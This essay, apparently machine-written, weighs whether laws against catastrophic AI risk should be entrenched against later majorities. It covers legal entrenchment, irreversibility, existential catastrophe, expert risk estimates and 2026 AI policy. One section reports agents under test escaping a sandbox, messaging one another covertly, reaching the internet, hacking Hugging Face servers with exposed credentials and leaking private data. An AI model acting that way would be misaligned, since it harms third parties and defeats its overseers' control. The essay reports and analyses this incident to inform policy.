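# Does the Irreversibility of AI Catastrophe Justify Binding Future Majorities?

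## What it means to bind a future majority

In a democracy, most laws last until a majority votes to repeal them. People who worry about the worst dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether laws that guard against those dangers should be an exception.

Suppose a legislature of 100 members votes 55 to 45 to forbid companies to release a very powerful AI model until a public licensing office has tested it. The law is a safeguard, a legal rule or institution meant to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. After an election two years later, the law's opponents hold 55 seats and want to repeal it. They complain that the tests are slow, catch nothing, and delay useful medical models. The old majority answers that the tests are the reason nothing has gone wrong.

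If the country still needs the licence, removing it is a wrongful repeal. If the licence does more harm than good and the new majority can't remove it, the result is wrongful retention. An ordinary law exposes the country mainly to wrongful repeal, because 51 votes are enough to end it. The old majority could have made wrongful retention the main risk instead by requiring 67 votes for repeal from the start. Its 45 remaining members could then block the new majority from repealing the law.

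### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, note that scholars discuss the term more often than they define it, and identify two common tests. Under the majority test, a rule is entrenched if a present majority wants to remove it but cannot. Under the enactment test, it is entrenched if removing it is harder than adopting it was. A law that passes with 51 votes and needs 67 for repeal is entrenched under both. The US Constitution is less clearly entrenched under the enactment test, because adopting it also required far more than a bare majority.

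Entrenchment comes in degrees. The table runs from weakest to strongest, and the ordinary statute at the top is the baseline.

| Degree | What the new majority of 55 must do to end the licence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Pass a repeal, for which 51 votes suffice |
| Waiting period | Pass a repeal and wait, or pass it again after a set time or another election |
| Supermajority | Find 12 more votes, if the threshold is two-thirds |
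| Constitutional amendment | In the United States, usually win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states |
| Unamendable clause | Replace the constitution or break with it, since no lawful vote is enough |

The order is rough, since a ten-year wait binds a two-year legislature much more tightly than a 55 per cent threshold does. But under a waiting period, a majority that keeps its support eventually gets its way, whereas under a two-thirds rule, 34 members can preserve the licence for as long as they hold their seats.

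Truly unamendable clauses are rare. In the American example, no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

Treaties bind through other states, so they don't fit on this scale. Suppose the legislature backs its licence with a treaty in which twenty countries promise one another to test powerful models. The new majority can still repeal the domestic law. In the United States, Congress can even pass a statute that overrides a treaty in American courts. But the promise to the other nineteen governments stands until the country withdraws on the treaty's terms, and breaking that promise has consequences abroad. Governments have deliberately used treaties to bind their successors. Levinson and Sachs describe work by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik on the human rights agreements of the late 1940s, which found that support for binding obligations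 came mostly from newly established democracies, while established democracies and dictatorships tended to reject them. He argues that shaky new governments wanted to lock in democracy against their opponents at home.

### Why a "permanent" statute can still fall to a simple majority

The drafters of the licence law could write "this Act is permanent" into it, but a later legislature might still be able to repeal it. An Ohio statute "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. A later legislature moved the seat anyway, and in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the US Supreme Court allowed the move. The Court reasoned that each legislature has the same power to repeal that its predecessor had to enact, "neither more nor less".

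The case applies the principle, which has a long history in Britain, that one legislature cannot bind its successors. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal fails in the same way as the word "permanent". On the consensus view that Levinson and Sachs summarise, a later Congress could disregard the clause and repeal the statute by the usual procedure. It could also pass a contrary law, since the later of two conflicting statutes prevails.

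A statute can, as a matter of logic, protect itself from repeal by a simple majority. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) shows this with a ban on bicycles in a park, and the same reasoning applies to an AI licence. Let P be the rule that no company may release a model without a licence, and let R be the rule that repealing P takes a two-thirds vote. R protects P, but nothing protects R, so a simple majority can repeal R and then P. Adding another clause to protect R leaves that new clause unprotected. A single clause, R\*, avoids this regress by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal either P or R\* itself.

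So a self-protecting statute is coherent. A rule of constitutional law defeats it, and courts could in principle drop that rule. Posner and Vermeule think the rule should go, but nearly everyone else who has written on it disagrees.

A later majority could evade even a perfectly drafted R*. In the park example, Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that reclassifies newer bicycles as "shmicycles", orders the police to ignore cyclists, or closes the park and reopens it as a recreational area. A majority hostile to the AI licence could raise the threshold for "very powerful", or order the office to approve every application within a day. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges routinely deal with disguised conflicts between laws, for instance in tax cases. That seems a fair answer to the crude tricks, but it is less reassuring for a safeguard built on technical thresholds. These have to be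 updated anyway, and on paper an honest update may look much like one meant to defeat the safeguard.

In the United States, a waiting period or supermajority requirement protecting an AI safeguard will reliably bind later legislatures only if a constitution imposes it. State constitutions provide some ways to bind them. California's, for example, generally stops the legislature from repealing a statute that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the voters agree. Beyond such cases, the rule that one legislature cannot bind another has rarely been tested because, as Levinson and Sachs note, legislatures have seldom tried to pass unrepealable statutes.

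### Practical entrenchment

Politicians who want a law to last can also make it expensive to repeal. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which works through the legal rules for changing laws or choosing lawmakers. "Practical" is a plainer word for "functional" here. In the park example, a legislature that cannot pass an unrepealable ban on cycling can replace the concrete paths with gravel. The next majority can allow cycling again, but it has to pay to repave the paths.

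The standard example is Social Security, the American public pension, which Congress could end by ordinary statute. Older Americans were not an especially powerful group before the programme existed, but it gave them something to defend and the resources to organise. Politicians have been afraid to cut it since. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap" the programme.

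An interest group is only one of the available tools:

- Agencies. Lawmakers can hand decisions to a body that elected politicians do not directly control, as many countries do with central banks and interest rates.
- Contracts. If the government has signed long-term agreements, a new majority may have to pay damages to get out of them.
- Budgets. A programme with its own source of money, like Social Security with its payroll tax, doesn't have to win a fresh fight for funds every year.

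A law can be formally temporary but entrenched in practice. The tax cuts that Congress passed under President George W. Bush in 2001 and 2003 were set to expire in 2010, which is formally the reverse of entrenchment. But Levinson and Sachs cite political scientists who argue that the designers shaped the cuts so that pressure to extend them would build before they expired.

A law can last without either kind of entrenchment. Laws against murder have lasted a very long time because nearly everybody still wants them. Similarly, an AI safeguard that lasts through three elections because voters like it has not bound those voters.

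The closest detailed precedent for AI is probably climate law, where the harm is also long-lasting and the costs of prevention also come early. Levinson and Sachs discuss the legal scholar Richard Lazarus's proposals for a climate statute that could withstand later hostility. Lazarus considered making the statute unrepealable but decided against it, partly because of constitutional doubts and partly because an absolute ban on amendment would go too far. His alternatives were tradable emissions permits that would lose investors money if the statute were repealed, a link to treaty obligations, and officials with some insulation from short-term economic pressure. An AI equivalent could have a licensing office whose head serves a long fixed term and a testing industry that depends on the licence for its income. The same mechanism also works against safeguards, because companies that have invested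 on the assumption that no licence exists form an interest group as well.

### Where AI safeguards stand in late 2026

The invented election has a real counterpart. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration. The revoking order, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI. It also directed senior officials to review everything the government had done under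 the listed orders and to rescind or replace it as appropriate.

An executive order is weaker than even an ordinary statute, because the next president can revoke it with a signature. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly an unprotected safeguard can disappear, and that it can be removed as one line in a long list. It is not evidence that the repeal was wrongful, since someone who thought the reporting duty useless could look at the same dates and conclude that elections had worked as they should.

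Congress has not replaced it with a statute, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. These laws impose duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to MultiState (2025), it requires developers with revenue of $500 million or more to write detailed safety frameworks, and its threshold for "catastrophic risks" is an incident that injures 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below extinction. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds annual audits by independent outsiders.

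None of the three is formally entrenched. They are ordinary statutes, and a later legislature could repeal any of them by the ordinary process. Practical entrenchment has barely had time to develop. The Illinois audits might produce a little, since auditors who earn fees from the law would have a reason to defend it.

Federal lawmakers can also undo a state's safeguards. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a power known as preemption, so a federal majority can override a safeguard that a majority in Illinois still wants, even if it is written into the Illinois constitution. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that pairs preemption with a new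 federal safeguard, the power to stop the release of an unsafe model.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the new Congress would pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. But Hashim counted perhaps 56 Democratic senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto.

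The obstacles that make such a law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. Repeal would need the House, 60 senators while the filibuster survives, and a willing president. The law would not be entrenched by the enactment standard, because repealing it would be no harder than passing it. It would still be better protected than Executive Order 14110 was, but that protection would do little good if a later Congress kept the law but stopped paying the testers.

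The two sides disagree about whether lawmakers should seek more protection than that. Supporters of entrenchment argue that an AI catastrophe could be an unrecoverable loss, one that no later decision could reverse or adequately make up for, and that a single wrongful repeal could be enough to cause it. They conclude that lawmakers who see the danger should make the safeguard hard to repeal, in case later majorities do not see it. Opponents reply that correctability, the ability of later decision-makers to find an error in a rule and change the rule in time, is itself a safeguard, and that entrenchment weakens it. A mistaken rule that nobody can remove in time may also do permanent harm, for instance by keeping out a better one.

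## When a loss cannot be undone

In one sense, every loss is irreversible. Time runs only one way, as Sunstein pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Even a decision that looks easy to reverse has irreversible effects. If a government builds a highway and later tears it up, it can't recover the months when the land could have been used for something else.

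In this sense, the AI licence has irreversible effects whatever the new majority does. If the majority keeps it, a useful medical model may spend four months in the testing office, and patients can't get that time back. If the majority repeals it, the country goes without tests until someone restores them. Treating a wrongful repeal as irreversible but a wrongful retention as a temporary inconvenience requires a narrower definition of irreversibility.

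### Three narrower meanings

In the most familiar sense, a loss is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or when restoring it would be extremely hard. This is a matter of degree, since people can pay to regrow some forests but can't bring back the dead. Sunstein thinks that irreversibility in this sense is mostly one aspect of how serious a harm is. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for special precautions. The permanent loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife hardly calls for a special principle either, while the loss of a large forest full of animals is much more serious. Permanence makes a bad loss worse, but it doesn't make a trivial loss grave, and some permanent changes are improvements.

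Sunstein describes how some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, which made them more willing to halt projects. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in the 1980s and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. A court order can also do lasting damage. For example, closing a logging road could stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a forest.

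Economists use "irreversible" for sunk costs, money the investor can't get back. A company can't resell last year's advertising campaign, for example, as it could a bond. If an AI company spends $20 million on a laboratory for the tests its licence requires, and could resell it for only $12 million, the other $8 million is sunk. By building now, the company has also given up the chance to wait and see whether the law survives the next election. That chance has option value, the extra worth of keeping other choices open until more is known. Sunk costs often appear on both sides of a dispute about precaution. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and a country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions.

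People also call a loss irreversible when it removes something unique. If tigers die out, neither money nor another animal can replace them. Sunstein adds that unique goods are not infinitely valuable. People won't pay an unlimited amount to see their friends, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. So humanity's uniqueness doesn't show that every AI safeguard is worth its cost.

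Sunstein prefers the meanings of irreversibility based on sunk costs and uniqueness, because if "irreversible" only means "very serious," it adds little to the ordinary point that worse harms deserve more precaution.

### The act, the loss and the power to correct

The AI cases also require a distinction between irreversible acts and permanent harms, because some acts that cannot be undone do no harm, and an act can cause permanent harm even if someone quickly reverses it.

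Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, but once it publishes them it can't recall the copies, even if tests the next day show that the model is dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, however, publishing it causes no loss, even though it can't be undone.

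Deaths are irreversible losses, even when the act that caused them can be reversed. A hospital that installs a faulty diagnostic model can fully reverse that act by removing the model a week later, but it cannot bring back patients who died because of its errors.

Extinction would go further, because nobody would be left to correct anything afterwards. So would permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good any real influence over their future. The hospital, by contrast, can find the fault, compensate the families and test the next model properly, and the legislature can tighten the licence law.

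The deaths in the hospital are an unrecoverable loss, just as extinction would be. They also fit the definition in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, where Sunstein (2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing restores the earlier state or if whatever people can do is not enough. This is awkward for supporters of entrenchment, because American laws on drug testing and aircraft safety also prevent deaths, yet hardly anyone objects to Congress being able to repeal them by ordinary statute.

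So supporters need a stronger argument than that a wrongful repeal could cause an irreversible loss. They could argue that AI might cause such losses on a far larger scale than bad drugs or unsafe aircraft. Or they could argue that an AI catastrophe might take away the ability to correct mistakes. This second argument bears more directly on the dispute, because their opponents rely on that ability. A majority that wrongly repeals a drug law can pass it again after the first deaths, but if a wrongful repeal leads to extinction, no later majority will exist to do so.

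### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers call the largest losses of this sort existential catastrophes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) includes events in which intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or survives but suffers "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this definition as essentially equivalent to Toby Ord's shorter one, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". For Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, losing this potential means getting stuck in a bad set of futures. These could contain no humans, humans without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form that it can't escape.

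Bostrom's slightly different list includes extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most that technology could achieve. It also includes futures in which humanity reaches that level but in a dismal way that it cannot feasibly put right, or reaches it in good shape and later permanently ruins its prospects. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so the concept doesn't automatically favour more restrictive rules.

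One argument for why permanence matters so much comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the second would end all later history. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 (ten million billion) more lives of normal length.

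Greaves notes that extinction is less clearly an enormous loss on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. But Greaves expects that people who doubt that extinction is bad would still count some other outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes.

Bostrom also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the number of future lives. People may be badly confused about what a good future would be, so they have reason to preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. This is close to correctability on the scale of a whole civilisation, and opponents of entrenchment could fully accept it.

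The meaning of "potential" is unclear, and this matters for law. It might mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a totalitarian world government that has about a 1 per cent chance of ever being overthrown. Since the regime might fall, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Humanity's potential would then be intact, which can't be right.

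Greaves therefore prefers to measure the drop in expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, no better than extinction. If people were sure of a free future before the takeover and now have a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value has fallen from 100 to 1, a loss of 99 per cent. Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might mean losing 90 per cent of the expected value, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In this example, the takeover is a catastrophe under the 90 per cent threshold if the chance of escape is below 10 per cent, and under the 50 per cent threshold if it is below 50 per cent.

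"Unrecoverable" also needs to be defined loosely. For a legislature deciding what to do today, a loss that people have a 1 per cent chance of reversing is nearly as bad as one they have no chance of reversing. But with a loose definition, the two sides can disagree about whether a loss is unrecoverable simply because they disagree about the odds of reversing it.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

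In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on virtual computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents were supposed to work separately, but they exploited a software installation service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems.

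One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, an independent research institute, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

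The two companies could repair most of the damage. Hugging Face removed the agents' foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, according to IT Brief Australia. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI had never released the model that drove most of the attack, so it could quarantine the weights. Quarantine would have been useless if the weights had already been public.

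At least one act was probably irreversible, though the loss was small compared with an AI catastrophe. Some agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company can delete the dataset, but it can't retrieve copies that strangers may have already downloaded.

The timing is more worrying. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the package service. By 8 July the team had rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, but this first repair failed the same day, when agents set up a message board again and regained internet access. One internal team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm again until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

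OpenAI could correct the problem at any time by stopping the tests, and it began to do so on 19 July. But correctability also depends on people finding an error and fixing it in time, and for about two weeks the problem was larger than the one OpenAI was fixing.

### Mass death, gradual loss of control and takeover

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a disease that kills 50 million people, while parliaments, courts and laboratories keep working. The deaths cannot be undone, but the survivors can still ban the model, prosecute those responsible and build better defences.

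In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish civilisation-scale harm from three permanent endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Whether it led to irreversible collapse would depend on what was left, such as knowledge, the ability to cooperate and the means to rebuild. They also warn against inferring permanence from delay. If a society hasn't recovered after fifty years, its collapse has been long, but anyone who calls it irreversible still has to explain why recovery will never come.

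This rightly sets a high standard of proof for claims about permanent loss. Still, 50 million deaths would matter greatly even if civilisation recovered, and they could justify a very strict safeguard. But the argument that no later majority will be there to fix a mistake would not apply.

Gradual loss of control is harder to classify, because it may involve no disaster and no single irreversible act. A government might let AI systems run the power grid, then set the budget, then draft most of its laws. Each step would save money, and ministers could reverse any of them in the first year. Thirty years later, nobody might know how to run the grid without the systems, and a party elected on a promise to remove them might find that it can't. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this kind of path, in which officials keep their formal authority after losing their real influence. People would still vote,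 but a new majority would have no means of correcting the earlier decisions.

People reach this endpoint only when they depend heavily on AI and have permanently lost any realistic way of regaining control. But there is some reason to think each step gets harder to undo. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who observed that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun.

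Safeguards designed to detect accidents are also poorly suited to gradual loss of control. A law like California's, which defines catastrophic risk by injuries and property damage, might never be triggered during those thirty years.

A takeover, whether by an AI system or by a small group using one, seems the clearest case because it happens at a definite time, but people may still not know what they have lost. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship seizes the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to win within its members' lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made its rule permanent. Greaves argues that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if the public discovers the truth much later or never. A safeguard that takes effect only after a loss is proven permanent would therefore come too late.

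The difference between large harms and permanent ones also affects how lawmakers should judge a safeguard. Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk as a sum:

P(permanent endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent endpoint without catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe means civilisation-scale harm, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint after a catastrophe. The last term covers other paths to a permanent endpoint, such as gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, so the following numbers are invented. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 80 per cent, the first term is 10 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. Adding 1 per cent for gradual disempowerment brings the total chance of a permanent endpoint to 3 per cent.

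Suppose that a testing law cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but prevents only catastrophes from which people would have recovered. The 2 per cent chance of a permanent catastrophe is unchanged, and so is the total of 3 per cent. Q falls from 80 to 50 per cent, because half of the remaining catastrophes are now permanent. The law would still be excellent, since it might save millions of lives. But a legislator who wanted to entrench it specifically because of permanent loss would need evidence that it lowers either the 2 per cent or the remaining 1 per cent of the total.

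## The argument from irreversible loss, premise by premise

Evidence that a law lowers the chance of permanent loss supports only one step in the case for entrenching it. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. Advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe.
2. The safeguard lowers that chance.
3. A later majority may repeal the safeguard while the country still needs it.
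4. The catastrophe could happen before anyone corrects the repeal.
5. Entrenchment would prevent enough of these wrongful repeals to matter.
6. The harm that entrenchment does through wrongful retention is smaller, or people can recover from it.

If all six premises hold, lawmakers should entrench the safeguard. If the first four hold, an ordinary statute leaves the country in danger. Someone could accept those four and still reject entrenchment, because the case for it also depends on how well a particular barrier to repeal works (premise 5) and how much damage a mistaken rule can do while nobody can remove it (premise 6).

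### Two ways to state the argument

A supporter can put premise 6 in absolute terms, arguing that no wrongful retention could be as bad as human extinction, so lawmakers should accept any number of useless licences to avoid any chance of extinction. This version is attractive partly because it requires no estimates.

But the absolute version leaves out how likely each outcome is. Suppose an entrenched licence delays a medicine and 1,000 people die, while the entrenchment lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves an expected total of less than a hundredth of a life, but the absolute version still supports entrenchment. It also doesn't settle what to do if a safeguard that nobody can remove might raise the chance of extinction, for instance by blocking a better safeguard.

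The expected-value version multiplies each loss by its probability. Entrenchment is then worthwhile if

r × h × L > k × C

On the left, r is the amount by which entrenchment lowers the chance of a wrongful repeal, h is the chance that a wrongful repeal leads to an unrecoverable loss before anyone corrects it, and L is the size of that loss. On the right, k is the amount by which entrenchment raises the chance of wrongful retention, and C is the harm from wrongful retention.

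The two versions can give similar results. Someone who counts the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation would value the one-in-a-trillion reduction at 10,000 lives, ten times the deaths from the delayed medicine. With L that large, even tiny values of r and h are enough, and the main dispute is whether wrongful retention could also deprive humanity of its future. Someone who counts mainly the people alive today needs a realistic figure for h.

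### Expert estimates of the risk

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from a 2023 survey in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question set no deadline and asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

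The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. It isn't obvious which a legislator should use. The mean is the natural choice if every respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if many of the high answers came from people who had barely thought about the question.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who like LeCun won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, gives an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Some of these people mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but different definitions can hardly explain a gap that wide.

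Newer forecasts are mostly about mass death. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are imperfect estimates for premise 1, because they include recoverable disasters, which makes them too high, and also leave out disempowerment without mass death, which lowers them.

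The most alarming estimates use the lowest threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. Damage of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Getting roughly the same answer from several chatbots would not show a legislator that experts agree.

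Most of this disagreement doesn't affect premise 1, which requires only a non-negligible chance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10 per cent risk is far more than societies tolerate from other dangers. Nuclear regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. But 5 per cent is 500 times as large as 0.01 per cent, and a difference that large can change the answer in the expected-value version of the argument.

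### What a licence can prevent

Even if AI is dangerous, this particular licence may not reduce the danger. Blocking one step towards a disaster reduces the risk from that route, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, but showing that the total risk has fallen requires looking at the other routes too. For example, a test before release would have come too late to stop the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

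A catastrophe could also start with a foreign developer. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A licence is much milder than a pause, and it could still prevent accidents with American models. But it can't prevent a catastrophe that starts with a model trained abroad, which limits how far any national law can lower the total risk.

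A safeguard can also become less effective while its text stays the same. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Because algorithms improve, a model trained at that limit five years from now will be more capable than one trained at it today, possibly much more. So premise 2 may be true on the day the law passes and false ten years later.

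Nobody can directly measure how much a licence lowers the chance of an event that has never happened, so the evidence here is expert judgement from the MIT survey. Its respondents expected practical, cost-effective precautions to make AI harms less severe, but still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. This suggests safeguards help somewhat, but it is weak evidence about any single law and weaker evidence about permanent loss. Premise 2 therefore has less support than premise 1, although people who want the licence only as an ordinary statute rely on premise 2 just as much.

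### Whether later majorities will judge worse

Every legislature makes mistakes, so a later majority may be wrong to repeal the licence, just as the present one could have been wrong to pass it. Supporters of entrenchment therefore need a reason to trust the present majority's judgement over the later one's, and they can point to several.

One is racing. Scher and colleagues describe AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem in which those who worry about the danger might all prefer to slow down together, but any one that slows down alone falls behind. Governments can get stuck in the same way. As a rival country's models improve, the licence seems to put their own country at a greater disadvantage each year, even to legislators who think the danger is real.

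Lobbying is a second reason. Companies know exactly what the licence costs them, while the people it might save are scattered across the population and will never know who they are. The industry is divided, though. According to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were asking for more government oversight in September 2026, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia called the risks overblown.

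Short electoral horizons probably matter too. A politician who votes to keep the licence faces the consequences, delayed products and annoyed investors, before the next election. The benefit is preventing a disaster that would have happened perhaps twenty years later, and voters rarely reward politicians for that.

The most troubling possibility is that AI distorts voters' judgement. People could use it to mass-produce propaganda or tailor persuasive messages to each voter. If that worked, a later majority might understand less despite having more information. The evidence so far consists mainly of forecasts. The experts in the MIT survey ranked false information among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. The median expert on Forecasting Research's panel saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest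 economies will become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian government could repeal the licence without a real majority behind it, and it might not respect an entrenched law either.

On the other side, later majorities know more. They will have seen what the tests caught and missed, and how newer models behave. A legislature voting today can take the July break-in into account, which nobody could do in 2023. New information can even move a government that started out hostile to safeguards. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, issued a fuller AI order in June 2026. On 12 June it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models.

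Knowledge can keep later majorities from deciding in ignorance, but it does little to keep governments from racing, because two governments can fully understand the danger and still each refuse to slow down first.

The share of the later majority's repeals that would be justified also matters. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the country still needs the licence in ten years, and that a fairly competent majority would repeal a needed licence 20 per cent of the time and an unneeded one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrongful repeal is then 12 per cent (60 per cent of 20 per cent), and the chance of a justified one is 32 per cent (40 per cent of 80 per cent). Premise 3 is true in this example, yet a barrier that stopped every repeal would be more than twice as likely to stop a justified repeal as a wrongful one. If racing and propaganda raised the 20 per cent to 60 per cent,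 the chance of a wrongful repeal would be 36 per cent, slightly more than the chance of a justified one.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

President Trump's public statements between September and November 2026 show how quickly a leader's position on AI can change. On 13 September, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that Trump opposed a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

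On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated aim, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, so it was not purely a safety measure. By 9 November Trump was again open to guardrails and thought people could manage the risks, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

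Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and in the same speech opposed regulation that would stifle it. Reports of the speech differ on an important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he rejected "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says "globalist regulation". A president who rejects robust regulation would presumably oppose the licence, but one who rejects only globalist regulation might sign it.

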